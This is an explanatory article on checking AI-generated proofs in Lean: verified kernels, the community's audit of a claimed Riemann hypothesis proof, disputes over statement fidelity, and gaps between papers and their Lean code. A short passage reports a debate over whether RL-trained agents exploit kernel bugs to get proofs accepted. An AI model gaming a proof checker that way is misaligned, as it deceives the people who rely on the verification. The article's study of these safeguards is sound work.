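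Six days before the Collatz fix, Lean's developers had repaired another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug did not affect Comparator, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026).

### Kernels with proofs of their own

Fixing bugs one at a time doesn't show how many remain. As a more thorough response, de Moura announced in October, in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), that Lean now comes with four additional kernels. The command `lake check --paranoid` runs a project through all of them.

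One of the four, con-leche, comes with a proof that it is consistent. Everything it accepts has an interpretation in ordinary set theory, with types as sets and terms as their elements. A contradiction has no such interpretation, so con-leche cannot accept one unless set theory is inconsistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

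This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. A bug in that kernel could in principle have let it accept a faulty consistency proof. The proof also covers con-leche's source code but not the compiler that turns it into a running program. To reduce the risk from compiler bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved in Lean that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug would have to occur in both languages to cause the same error in both kernels.

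Lean's developers disagree about the danger from AI agents. In his 2026 slides, de Moura calls the kernel AI safety infrastructure and warns that agents trained by reinforcement learning "will exploit every shortcut". Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, considers that worry theoretical so far. He has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody explicitly asked it to, though publicity stunts have made it look as if agents do so unprompted. He decided to write a verified kernel because people were suddenly finding more bugs with AI. The disagreement has little effect on what a careful user should do, because rechecking a proof with several kernels protects against both accidents and attacks.

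Hales cares most about this last test. He values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability in support of science, and when he asks whether Lean is reliable, he begins with its logic. Type theory was one of two early responses to the paradox that Bertrand Russell found in 1901 by considering the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Ernst Zermelo's axioms, the other response, prevent anyone from forming such a set, while type theory makes it a syntax error to write one down. Hales takes reassurance from Werner's translation between the two systems, and Con-leche adds to it because its proof covers both the rules of Lean's logic and a program that applies them.

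The remaining difficulty is size. De Moura mentions a repository with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries with over a billion, and says the present way of running external kernels will not work at that scale. His team is working on more compact exports and on checkers that can recheck only the parts that have changed.

### The four tests on the Riemann hypothesis

Eight days after Buzzard's post, Alpöge released his 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis without a paper. The proof also covered the corresponding claim for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in arithmetic progressions. The Lean and Mathlib communities went through Buzzard's four questions in about a day.

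The first test was the easiest, because Alpöge had used Mathlib's vetted statement. Volunteers still reread the definitions by hand, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026).

For the other three, Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log. By late evening on 20 November, Sutherland had these results:

| Check | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors | Finished at 16:43 UTC |
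| List the axioms behind the five main theorems | Only the standard three | Not stated |
| Replay every file through Lean's kernel | All accepted | Finished about 18:17 UTC |
| Run nanoda on the full export | Accepted | 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| Run con-leche on the full export | Accepted | Just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| Compare the five theorems with the statement file, using con-leche | All match | Finished at 21:19 UTC |
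| Run lean4lean, another independent kernel, file by file | All accepted | Finished about 21:55 UTC |
| Run Lean's kernel on the full export | No verdict yet | Still running |
| Run Comparator from start to finish | Statements and axioms passed | Kernels still running |

Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files in the build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, so nobody had altered the definitions the statement uses.

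Repeating the checks took a large computer but not a supercomputer. Anyone who downloads the exported proof, a file of about 62 GB, can skip compilation and run Comparator with roughly 100 GB of memory and 70 GB of disk space, or con-leche with about 50 GB of memory. So outsiders did not have to borrow a machine from Anthropic the way Buzzard did for Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of people compiled the whole project anyway and got the same export.

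On 21 November, while some of the slower checks were still running, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof as correct and declared "full confidence" in the result. According to Maier, Lean's own kernel had accepted every compiled file but had not finished its separate run on the full export by the morning of 22 November, and Buzzard had said he was waiting for Comparator. By then four other kernels had accepted the export. An error would have had to get past all four and Lean's file-by-file check, so the communities had good grounds not to wait.

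People did more than run the tools. Community members wrote the file that isolates the statement and imports only Mathlib, and others contributed computing resources. Somebody also had to interpret results that were neither a pass nor a rejection. Lean4lean stopped on five files because they exceeded its default limit on the number of steps, and it accepted them with a higher limit. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with the newest Lean release declined the proof because they did not support one of its type definitions, which a newer version of con-leche did support. It took someone who understood the tools to recognize that neither result was evidence against the proof.

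Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, on a proof that an Anthropic employee had found with Claude. That would be a reason for doubt if his log were the only evidence, but he also published his files with digital fingerprints that let others detect any change, and other people got the same results on their own machines.

Volunteers also found a way to test the statement without relying on anyone's reading of Mathlib's zeta function. Robin's inequality is a claim about ordinary whole numbers. If σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n, then

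σ(n) < e^γ · n · log log n for every n > 5040,

where γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant. Mathematicians have known since the 1980s that this is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's theorem with an existing formalization to derive the inequality, and that the combined result passed a complete Comparator run. If Mathlib's version of the hypothesis had been trivially true, it could hardly have yielded such a strong conclusion about divisors.

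### Human review as a bottleneck

Faster kernels and larger computers can shorten the last three of Buzzard's tests, but they do not help anyone decide whether a formal statement matches a paper. Rute predicted in September 2025 that human review would become a bottleneck as large AI-written projects grew more common.

He did not want people to read every lemma, but he was unsure what the standard should be for checking the statement and its new definitions. He asked whether reviewers could blindly trust the definitions in Mathlib. One option was to trace the definitions back to common ones that many theorems already use.

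The checking was manageable for the strong prime number theorem. Its statement used only one definition from outside Mathlib, and a group planned to clean up the proof for their own project, so people would examine it much more closely. The theorem was also about a century old, and Rute pointed out that nobody would have doubted it even if the AI's proof had turned out to be wrong. Lech's conjecture, which OpenAI claims to have proved, was not already an established theorem.

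## The view that the remaining judgement cannot be automated

Rute expected human review to become a bottleneck. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) argue that it will remain one, because no machine can take over the judgement still needed after proofs are machine-checked. Maher Kallel is a strategy consultant, and Mohamed El Louadi works at the University of Tunis. They wrote the paper in late August 2026, four weeks after OpenAI released ten AI-generated results with Lean proofs, and take no position on whether the mathematics is right.

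They think that people who call a proof "verified" run three questions together:

| Layer | Question | Who or what answers it | Cost as more claims arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivational validity | Does every step of the proof follow the rules? | A kernel | Falls towards zero |
| Representational fidelity | Does the formal statement, with its definitions, mean the informal question? | An expert who knows both the subject and the formal language | Roughly constant for each claim |
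| Epistemic significance | Is the result new, important and well framed? | The research community, over time | Rises |

Representational fidelity is the same as statement fidelity. Miranda and Buzzard also leave people to judge it. Kallel and El Louadi go further and claim that only validity can be mechanized, even in principle.

### An older dispute about computer programs

The claim goes back to a debate in *Communications of the ACM* about whether computer programs can be proved correct. As Kallel and El Louadi recount it, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians trust a theorem because of a social process in which many people read, doubt, simplify, teach and use it. They argued that a formal verification of a program cannot earn the same trust because it is too long and tedious for anyone to read. Many people took the later success of proof assistants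 as a refutation. Kallel and El Louadi agree that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were wrong to dismiss mechanical checking, but think they were right that a proof nobody has read gives nobody confidence in what it means.

James Fetzer argued in 1988 that a formal proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that a physical computer will behave that way, because a proof relates formal objects to each other and a computer is not a formal object. Kallel and El Louadi apply this argument to mathematics, with mathematicians' shared understanding of a question in place of the computer. People pass that understanding on through papers, seminars and examples, and no formal text contains all of it.

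The analogy is looser than they suggest. A chip can overheat, and no reasoning about symbols would reveal that. Textbook definitions are already exact enough to reason with, so the gap between a textbook and Lean is much smaller than the gap between a program and a chip. A reader who finds a mismatch can usually demonstrate it, as with the zeros in the misstatement of Fermat's Last Theorem. But Fetzer's argument still applies to the gap that remains.

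### The regress

Suppose a program has to decide whether a formal statement S expresses an informal question Q. Programs can only compare formal objects, so it needs a formal version of Q, S′. But deciding whether S′ expresses Q is the original problem again. The program could check S′ against a further version, S″, and so on, until a person judges that a formal statement means what they had in mind. Kallel and El Louadi call this the *grounding regress*.

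People who hold this view argue against the hope that autoformalization will one day check itself. Researchers score autoformalization systems on benchmarks that pair informal statements with formal ones, and people decide which pairs are correct. A high score shows that a system agrees with those past judgements, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will correctly translate a question nobody has yet paired with a formal statement.

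Machines can take over more of this judgement than Kallel and El Louadi allow, because people can choose where the regress stops. When volunteers derived Robin's inequality from Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis, they replaced a judgement about the extended zeta function with one about sums of divisors. The Carleson project similarly derived the classical theorem from its generalization. Each time, the kernel checked the link between a hard-to-read statement and an easier one, and people judged the easier one. Such a link is only partial evidence if it runs in one direction, but it leaves people much less to judge.

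### More claims than readers

Kallel and El Louadi describe the practical consequence with a simple model. Let g be the cost of generating one claim with a machine-checked proof, a the expert hours needed to audit its statement, and H the hours that experts in a field can spare each month. If a laboratory has a monthly budget B, then

claims produced per month = B/g

claims audited per month ≤ H/a

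Suppose a laboratory spends $100,000 a month producing claims at $2,000 each, and the specialists in one field have 40 hours a month for audits that take 20 hours each. The laboratory produces 50 claims a month and the specialists audit 2, or 4%, which leaves 576 unaudited after a year. If the cost falls to $200 a claim, the laboratory produces 500 a month and the specialists still audit 2, or 0.4%. The machine check is as good a sign of validity as before, but it gives a reader less and less reason to think that anyone has judged the statement.

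Kallel and El Louadi add that people used to do part of this audit just by reading the proof. Someone who follows a proof line by line has to understand the objects in it and will often notice if the statement is silly. That incidental check is lost when the kernel checks the proof instead.

For the value of g, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, and Kallel and El Louadi read this as the cost per problem, although the wording could also mean the total for all ten. Willison also points out that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had spent similar amounts on without solving them. Kallel and El Louadi want laboratories to publish the number of attempts, because institutions cannot otherwise estimate how much auditing to prepare for.

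The model's pessimistic result depends on a and H staying where they are, and the regress does not imply that they will. A person may have to make the last judgement, but software can still make it quicker. If fifty claims rely on the same Mathlib definition, one audit of the definition serves them all, which is why Kallel and El Louadi themselves recommend library definitions. Many claims can also go unaudited until somebody wants to use them. Kallel and El Louadi concede that mathematicians are slowly becoming more fluent in formal languages, which would raise H. They also propose that journals treat reading the formal statement as a separate job, with a named reader who gets credit and, if possible, pay, which could raise H sooner.

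### Two announcements by OpenAI

Kallel and El Louadi rely mainly on a contrast between two OpenAI results from 2026. The earlier result is the discrete geometry disproof that Miranda could not follow. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that, for any fixed ε > 0, the number stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. On 20 May OpenAI announced arrangements of points that exceed this bound for some fixed ε > 0.

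The same day, Alon, Bloom and colleagues published *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, which gives a digested, simplified and slightly generalized proof in only a few pages. They traced the proof's crucial ideas to earlier work in number theory and calculated that ε can be about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. One of them, Will Sawin, had noticed that a single prime number was enough where the AI had used several. Kallel and El Louadi credit five mathematicians with this work, but the paper has nine authors.

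OpenAI's ten results of 1 August had stronger formal support. The Lean code contained no `sorry` and used only the standard axioms, and OpenAI supplied separate statement files and configurations for Comparator. But the project's metadata listed its review status as "agent-reviewed", so the only recorded review was by an AI. The fourth result, a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, drew a critique within a day. Kallel and El Louadi report that four weeks later people were arguing about whether the critic's institution existed, and some were asking language models which side was right. They found no public sign that any specialist had read the 223-line formal statement and explained what it meant. They conclude that there are now plenty of proofs but few people able to settle disputes about them.

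Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge that they chose the two cases because they are well documented, not because they are representative. The cases also differ in other ways. In May, the mathematicians had seen the proof before the announcement. Erdős's conjecture involves only points and distances, which left little room for doubt about what the AI had proved. A Lean version of that proof now exists too, under *Erdos90* in a repository by plby.

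The August release contains a fairer comparison. Another of its ten results was the existence of non-sofic groups, which are, roughly, infinite groups that finite permutations cannot approximate. In *On the existence of non-sofic groups*, Thom (2026) recalls that colleagues were already asking for his opinion when he woke up on 1 August. He found that his own work with Gábor Kun played a decisive part in the proof, and he explained the ideas on the website MathOverflow a few days later. This result came from the same laboratory on the same date as the Connes result, with the same kind of Lean proof. So experts can understand a result quickly even when its proof is machine-checked. It seems to have mattered more that an expert recognized the argument and was happy to explain it.

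### The dispute about Connes's conjecture

Alain Connes's conjecture concerns how much one can recover about a group from its *group von Neumann algebra*, an algebra of operators built from the group. The algebra does not always determine the group. For example, the numbers 0 to 3, added modulo 4, form a group, and so do pairs of binary digits added without carrying. These groups differ because any pair of digits added to itself gives 00, whereas 1 + 1 = 2 in the first group. Yet both yield the same algebra, whose elements are lists of four complex numbers.

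Connes conjectured that this cannot happen to a countable group that meets two conditions:

- **Infinite conjugacy classes (ICC).** The group is infinite, and for every element g except the identity, the expression hgh⁻¹ takes infinitely many values as h runs through the group. Both four-element groups fail this test. They are finite, and since order doesn't matter in them, hgh⁻¹ is always just g.
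- **Kazhdan's property (T).** Roughly, whenever the group acts by rotations on a space, possibly an infinite-dimensional one, and almost fixes some vector, it also fixes some nonzero vector exactly.

Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, explains how OpenAI's counterexample works. It starts with two infinite commutative groups, only one of which has elements of order four, like the number 1 in the example above. A third group acts on both, and combining it with each gives two larger groups. A Fourier transform turns each commutative group into a space of points that the third group moves around. The algebra of each larger group depends only on this movement, not on the addition rule that distinguishes the commutative groups. The movement is the same in both cases, so the two larger groups have the same algebra. The third group has no elements of finite order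 except the identity, so only one of the larger groups contains elements of order four, and the two groups are therefore different.

The critique came from J. L. Nielsen. According to 梦晨 (2026), in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！*, a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, Nielsen traced the 37,000 lines of Lean and concluded that one of the groups satisfied neither condition. He suggested three ways in which Lean might have accepted the proof anyway:

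1. The code's definition of property (T) differs from Kazhdan's.
2. The proof covers only part of the group, but the code credits it to the whole.
3. The group in the code is not the one that OpenAI's document describes.

Kallel and El Louadi class the dispute over ICC as a problem of fidelity, and an especially laborious one to resolve, because in their view nobody can do so by reading the statement alone. But they report that the formal statement explicitly includes the standard ICC condition. In that case the kernel has already checked that the groups satisfy it. If a lemma covered only part of a group, the kernel would have rejected the step that applied it to the rest. If OpenAI's document misdescribes the group, the document needs correcting, but the Lean theorem still provides groups with the required properties. Only the worry about property (T) is a question of fidelity, and a specialist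 can answer it by reading the definition.

Nielsen also wrote his objections in Lean, and they compiled without errors. Unless Lean is inconsistent, valid proofs cannot show that the same group both is and is not ICC, so his code must concern a different group or a different condition from OpenAI's.

A kernel bug could in principle have let a false proof through. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reports that the release specified Lean 4.32.0, which predates both of July's kernel repairs. Rerunning the proof on repaired kernels would remove that doubt, although none of Nielsen's three explanations involves a bug.

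Kallel and El Louadi raise one real question about whether OpenAI's definition of property (T) is faithful. Lean sorts its types into levels called universes, and the definition covers only spaces in the same universe as the group. A countable group in the lowest universe that passes this test cannot fail on a larger space. If the group almost fixed a vector in a huge space but fixed none exactly, the same would be true in the part of the space generated by moving that one vector around, and that part is small enough to have a copy in the lowest universe. It takes a specialist to raise the question and see the answer, but somebody could then prove the answer in Lean.

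The case against the conjecture no longer depends on OpenAI's proof. With help from GPT-5.6 Sol, Zhou had drafted a separate counterexample by 27 July, before the announcement. The counterexample keeps one commutative group throughout and changes only how another group acts on it. Zhou checked selected parts of the argument in Lean and reviewed the rest by hand. Weisstein's entry in the reference work MathWorld, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, treats the conjecture as disproved.

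Sienicki and Sienicki, who organized a review of all ten results, reported in September that nobody had confirmed an error in the Connes proof, though only one of their 18 assessments covered it. A stronger claim, that infinitely many different groups of this kind can share one algebra, still rests on OpenAI's work alone. Three days after their report, theHigherGeometer was still passing on the critique's assertion that the conjecture remained open, although Zhou's counterexample had already shown that assertion to be false.

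So the kernel's check had settled more of this dispute than Kallel and El Louadi recognize. Their worry about scarce experts is still partly justified, because AI makes objections as well as theorems easy to produce. They note that the critique appeared to be machine-generated, and people still had to spend time answering it.

### Ambiguity and the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues give a mathematical argument that no AI can translate every text faithfully. In their example, a textbook author lists polynomial equations, each with a parameter n and several unknowns. The author picks one equation and defines m as the least natural number n for which it has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(m + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if m exists. If the equation has a solution for every n, m and r do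 not exist, and a faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark.

The equation x + y = n shows what can go wrong. It always has the solution x = n, y = 0, so m does not exist. A simplified version of their Lean code nevertheless compiles:

```
noncomputable def m : ℕ :=
  sInf {n : ℕ | ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ n}

noncomputable def r : ℚ := 1 / (m + 1)

theorem expand : (r + 1) ^ 2 = r ^ 2 + 2 * r + 1 := by
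  ring
```

In Lean, `sInf` gives the smallest element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. Here the set is empty, so m is 0, r is 1, and the proof succeeds.

Anyone can spot the problem with x + y = n, but no program can do so for every equation on the list once there are enough unknowns (nine suffice). This holds even for a program with access to an oracle for the halting problem, which determines whether any given computation ever stops. A search for solutions stops exactly when it finds one, so the program could use the oracle to check whether the equation has a solution for n = 0, then for n = 1, and so on. If every n has a solution, the program will keep checking forever, and it has no general way to determine this in advance. Deciding whether m exists is therefore harder than the halting problem. Bastounis and colleagues extend the result to ambiguities at arbitrarily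 high levels of difficulty.

A worst-case theorem like this rules out a program that handles every possible text correctly, but it implies very little about ordinary statements. AI systems have proved hard theorems even though no program can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. Mathematicians normally show that an object exists before they use it. Where they haven't, a translator can ask, or can add the existence of m as a hypothesis that the reader will see. Bastounis and colleagues themselves expect a trustworthy translator to report that it often doesn't know whether a translation is possible. Their example is more useful as a warning that `sInf`, like Mathlib's derivative function, has a default value that can hide a missing assumption.

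### Whether an AI reviewer could do the job

Neither the regress nor the ambiguity theorem shows that people can judge fidelity better than machines. A specialist who reads the Lean version of Connes's conjecture compares it with an understanding acquired from papers, seminars and examples, and can't prove that this understanding is right. A second specialist would have the same problem. Mathematicians also have no general method for deciding whether m exists. If nobody can prove fidelity, an AI reviewer only has to judge it as well as a good human reader does, which can be tested by measuring error rates.

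In an early test that went badly, Meta relied mainly on other AIs to check whether its translations of 26 textbooks were faithful. Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy, quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, could not find a formalized statement in it without a fatal error. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better more recently, taking just over three minutes to describe each of two mismatches between the company's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code, although the people asking had told it which result to examine.

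Human reviewers also make mistakes. Sienicki and Sienicki had to withdraw an objection to OpenAI's proof about quantum games because it addressed a formula that was not in the manuscript. Software that extracted the text from a PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which changed the probability of failing into the probability of succeeding. The objection was plausible for the altered formula.

Even if an AI reviewer matched human accuracy on average, it could miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the statement. In August OpenAI's model produced both the arguments and the Lean code, and an AI also did the recorded review. Two kernels are safer than one partly because different people wrote them, and AI reviewers would need similar independence. People would also have to judge a sample of statements to measure the reviewers' error rate. Kallel and El Louadi's point about benchmarks is sound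 to that extent, but judging a sample takes far less time than judging every statement.

The evidence about what a published conjecture means is public, and an AI can read it as well as a person can. But when somebody poses a new question, the reviewer, whether human or AI, may have to ask them what they meant.

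## The view that a checked theorem does not replace reading the paper

An AI-written result often comes as a Lean proof, which a kernel checks, and a paper for people to read. If specialists have confirmed that the formal statement matches the paper's main theorem, and several kernels have accepted the proof, people have excellent reason to believe the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the paper can still be wrong, because nobody has compared its argument with the one in the code.

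The mismatch comes from the way AI systems produce such proofs. The AI receives a theorem already stated correctly in Lean, together with a proof in ordinary language. Using the written proof as a guide, it writes a Lean version and revises it until Lean accepts it. Any valid proof of the theorem counts as success. If the written proof contains an error, the AI can succeed only by departing from it.

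### Two small examples

In one of their tests, a user gave ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The accompanying proof relied on two false claims, that the cubic factors as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that both factors are nonnegative for such x. At x = 0 the cubic equals 1 but the factorization gives −1, and x − 1 is negative when x < 1.

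The user asked for this argument as a Lean proof that compiles. ChatGPT returned a valid proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The square cannot be negative, and neither can x + 1 when x ≥ −1. In Lean, the repaired argument can be as short as this:

```
theorem cubic_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
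  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

The line that begins with `have` states the factorization, and the tactic `ring` proves it by algebra. If the line stated the user's factorization instead, `ring` would fail. So Lean catches the error, but the finished file doesn't show it, and a reader told only that "the proof compiles" may conclude that the written proof was right.

In another test the written proof was correct, and ChatGPT replaced it anyway. The theorem concerns a symmetric matrix A, a square table of real numbers in which the entry aᵢⱼ in row i and column j always equals aⱼᵢ. It asserts that the trace of A², the sum of its diagonal entries, is never negative. The written proof switches to coordinates in which every entry of A off the diagonal is 0. This does not change the trace of A², which is now the sum of the squares of A's diagonal entries, called its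 eigenvalues. ChatGPT's Lean proof never changes coordinates. It multiplies the matrix out and uses the symmetry directly:

tr(A²) = Σ aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ = Σ aᵢⱼ² ≥ 0

For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), the eigenvalues are 3 and −1, so the written proof gives 9 + 1 = 10. The Lean proof gives 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10. The Lean proof is simpler, and most mathematicians would probably prefer it. But it does not check whether suitable coordinates exist or whether switching to them preserves the trace, so it would not have caught a mistake in either step of the written proof.

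### The Navier–Stokes paper

The same thing happened with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem. The paper is 166 pages long and OpenAI took 17 hours to verify the proof in Lean, according to the blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*. Bastounis and colleagues claim that the paper and the Lean code contain different proofs, and they examine two steps in detail. They accept that the code shows the theorem is correct, but take no position on whether the proof in the paper is right.

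Lemma 8.6 of the paper is about functions on a torus, which one can picture as a square whose opposite edges are joined. The operator N measures how fast a function changes in one fixed direction:

N = (√2 − 1) ∂/∂y₁ + ∂/∂y₂

Its inverse, N⁻¹, works backwards. Given a function F whose average is 0, N⁻¹F is the function with average 0 whose rate of change in that direction is F. The lemma limits the size of N⁻¹F and its derivatives. If ‖G‖ₘ stands for the largest absolute value reached by G or any of its derivatives up to order m, the two versions are:

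Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The constants C and K may depend on m but not on F. The Lean bound is weaker because anyone who uses it must control one more derivative of F.

The extra derivative comes from how each proof adds up waves. Both split F into simple waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂), where a larger |k| means a higher frequency. Taking m derivatives multiplies a wave's size by at most roughly |k|ᵐ, and applying N⁻¹ multiplies it by at most a constant times 1 + |k|. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/(1 + |k|)ᵐ⁺⁴. After both operations, each wave's size is therefore at most a constant times 1/(1 + |k|)³. The sum of these bounds over all pairs k is finite, since any power above 2 is enough in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses a sum with the fourth power instead, so it needs m + 5 derivatives.

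The paper's reasoning here looks sound, so its bound is probably correct, but the kernel hasn't checked it. The theorem still holds because the Lean proof uses the weaker bound.

The other example, the pressure-flux bound, differs in both its form and its proof. It belongs to an argument that a certain version of the equations has only one solution. The argument takes two solutions, calls the difference between their velocities w and the difference between their pressures π, and aims to show that w is 0. To work in a limited region, it uses a cutoff function χ that equals 1 up to a distance R from the centre and falls smoothly to 0 further out. The integral of π w·∇χ measures the effect of the pressure in the zone where the cutoff falls. Both versions limit this effect:

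Paper: |∫ π w·∇χ| ≤ (C/R) · [(B + 1)·B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)·B^(3/4)]

Lean: |∫ π w·∇χ| ≤ C · [(B^(1/2) + 1)·(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)·B^(3/4)]

B measures the size of w inside the region, and A measures the size of its gradient, which is how sharply w varies from place to place. The last terms of the two bounds agree once the paper's 1/R is multiplied in. The other terms differ because only the Lean bound involves A. The paper has an inequality that bounds B in terms of A, but removing A from the Lean bound would require an inequality that bounds A in terms of B. The Lean version is stronger in another respect, since it holds at every moment and the paper's holds at almost every moment.

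Both proofs recover the pressure from the velocities with *Riesz transforms*, operators that multiply each wave by a factor depending only on its direction. The paper bounds them with a theorem from the literature about functions whose size is measured by its 3/2 power. The Lean proof instead uses only the case of squares, which follows easily from the definition. It reaches that case through a Sobolev inequality, which bounds a function's size by the size of its gradient, and this step brings A into the bound. The kernel has therefore checked a complete argument, but not the paper's use of the cited theorem.

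Bastounis and colleagues found that comparing a paper with its code is delicate and very time-consuming, and they expect more mismatches between the two, including in OpenAI's companion paper on the Euler equations. But OpenAI describes its repository as formalizing "the results presented in" the two papers, which need not mean every proof in them. A reader would be wrong to assume that the code covers more than it does, as with the papers whose Lean code omits the main theorem.

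If an AI translated the Lean proof back into English to replace the original paper, somebody would still have to check the translation, as Bastounis and colleagues point out. However, the new paper would at least start from an argument known to work.

### What readers found in ten AI-written papers

For the ten results that OpenAI released in August, there is some evidence about the written proofs as well as the Lean code. Sienicki and Sienicki drew together 18 assessments, with at least one for each result, that their review project had collected by 27 August. Apart from the objection about quantum games that they had to withdraw, the reviewers did not report a confirmed mathematical error in any of the main results. But most reviewers did not reconstruct a whole proof, and they only partly checked several of the results that the proofs rely on. These six results show how much the coverage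 varied:

| Result | What reviewers checked | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of a method for bounding sphere packings | Signs, scaling and limits; one reviewer recalculated the main constant, about 0.6044 | A fresh derivation of every estimate |
| Bounds for error-correcting codes | Numerical and structural claims | Steps that need specialists in representation theory and compactness arguments |
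| Existence of non-sofic groups | The construction | Close matching of definitions with imported results |
| Counterexample to Connes's conjecture | The main construction | A second opinion, since only one assessment covers it |
| Difficulty of the closest vector problem | The argument's structure and its exponents | Some abbreviated calculations |
| Ehrhart's volume conjecture | The written proof, without confirming an error | Several steps too compressed to verify |

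Ehrhart's conjecture is the best example of how a checked theorem differs from a checked paper. It bounds the volume of a convex body whose centre of mass is the only interior point with whole-number coordinates. OpenAI's Lean code for the main result contains no `sorry`. Yet one of the two reviewers asked for a major revision, because the written proof passes too quickly over several limits and the conditions for using some of its tools. The other asked only for minor changes. Neither had a counterexample, so Sienicki and Sienicki call the verification of the written argument incomplete.

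Later research can also support a theorem without supporting the paper's proof of it. The closest vector problem asks for the point of a regular grid nearest to a given point. OpenAI showed that, under standard assumptions, it is hard to approximate the answer to within a factor of n^(1/400), where n is the dimension. Zhao Song's later paper raised this factor to almost n^(1/8). If Song's theorem is right, OpenAI's weaker one follows, even if OpenAI's proof has a flaw. By contrast, Francesco Fournier-Facio used the technique in OpenAI's paper on non-sofic groups to build a different example, so he had to engage with the argument itself.

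Sienicki and Sienicki wrote some of the reviews themselves, so this was not an outside audit. They disclose this, as well as their use of AI to help write the article, and warn that the 18 documents do not amount to 18 independent reviewers. The reports are still useful because they record which parts nobody has checked, so a future reader can start there.

### Taking a theorem on authority

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, raises a more general objection in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but he considers that belief basically an appeal to authority. In his view, he won't know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

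Friedman takes this standard from Descartes, who resolved to accept nothing that he could still doubt. It is too strict for most of life, where people have to rely on their senses, but Friedman thinks mathematicians can meet it because their objects are abstract. He borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis. Someone testing the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points can try to picture a line that meets it in three. They will fail, and the attempt will convince them. It will also sharpen their mental picture of lines and circles, and Friedman suggests that experienced mathematicians owe their intuition to many years of this exercise.

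He also uses the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes's account of deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic, who accepts a claim only when the argument leaves no way to reject it. Lean automates the sceptic's part, since it rejects any step without a justification. But a human sceptic understands the subject better after the dialogue, while somebody who is only told that Lean's kernel accepted the proof does not.

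Friedman's standard excludes much of what mathematicians know, because they routinely cite theorems whose proofs they have never read and trust that a referee did. For most readers, a kernel's check is easier to repeat than a referee's judgement, since it only requires a large enough computer. So the argument gives little reason to doubt a Lean theorem, and Friedman does not use it that way. It works better as a description of what people miss if they rely on the certificate without reading the paper.

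DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply a similar argument to mathematicians as a group in *The Industrialization of Noise*. They and Alan Perlis wrote the 1979 paper on proof as a social process. They describe OpenAI's October release of 722 papers as industrial pollution, arguing that posting the papers does not submit them to that social process and uses up the attention the process depends on.

### Asking authors to explain their results

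The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, now requires authors to be able to explain their results. The programme committee for the 2027 meeting notes in *Explaining the New Policies* that authors can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. Such authors would struggle to answer basic questions after a talk, and the conference exists partly so that people can learn from one another.

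Each STOC submission must include a video in which an author explains the paper. The *Author Video Instructions* call for 20 to 30 minutes on the problem, the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties the authors had to overcome. At least one listed author must appear and speak. Authors can use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

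The instructions forbid authors to use the video to correct an error or supply a missing proof. STOC's *Call for Papers* requires written proofs that let readers fully verify the main claims. It also requires every author to be human and limits each to five submissions. The committee made the submissions public and removed anonymity, partly so that authors would stand behind their work.

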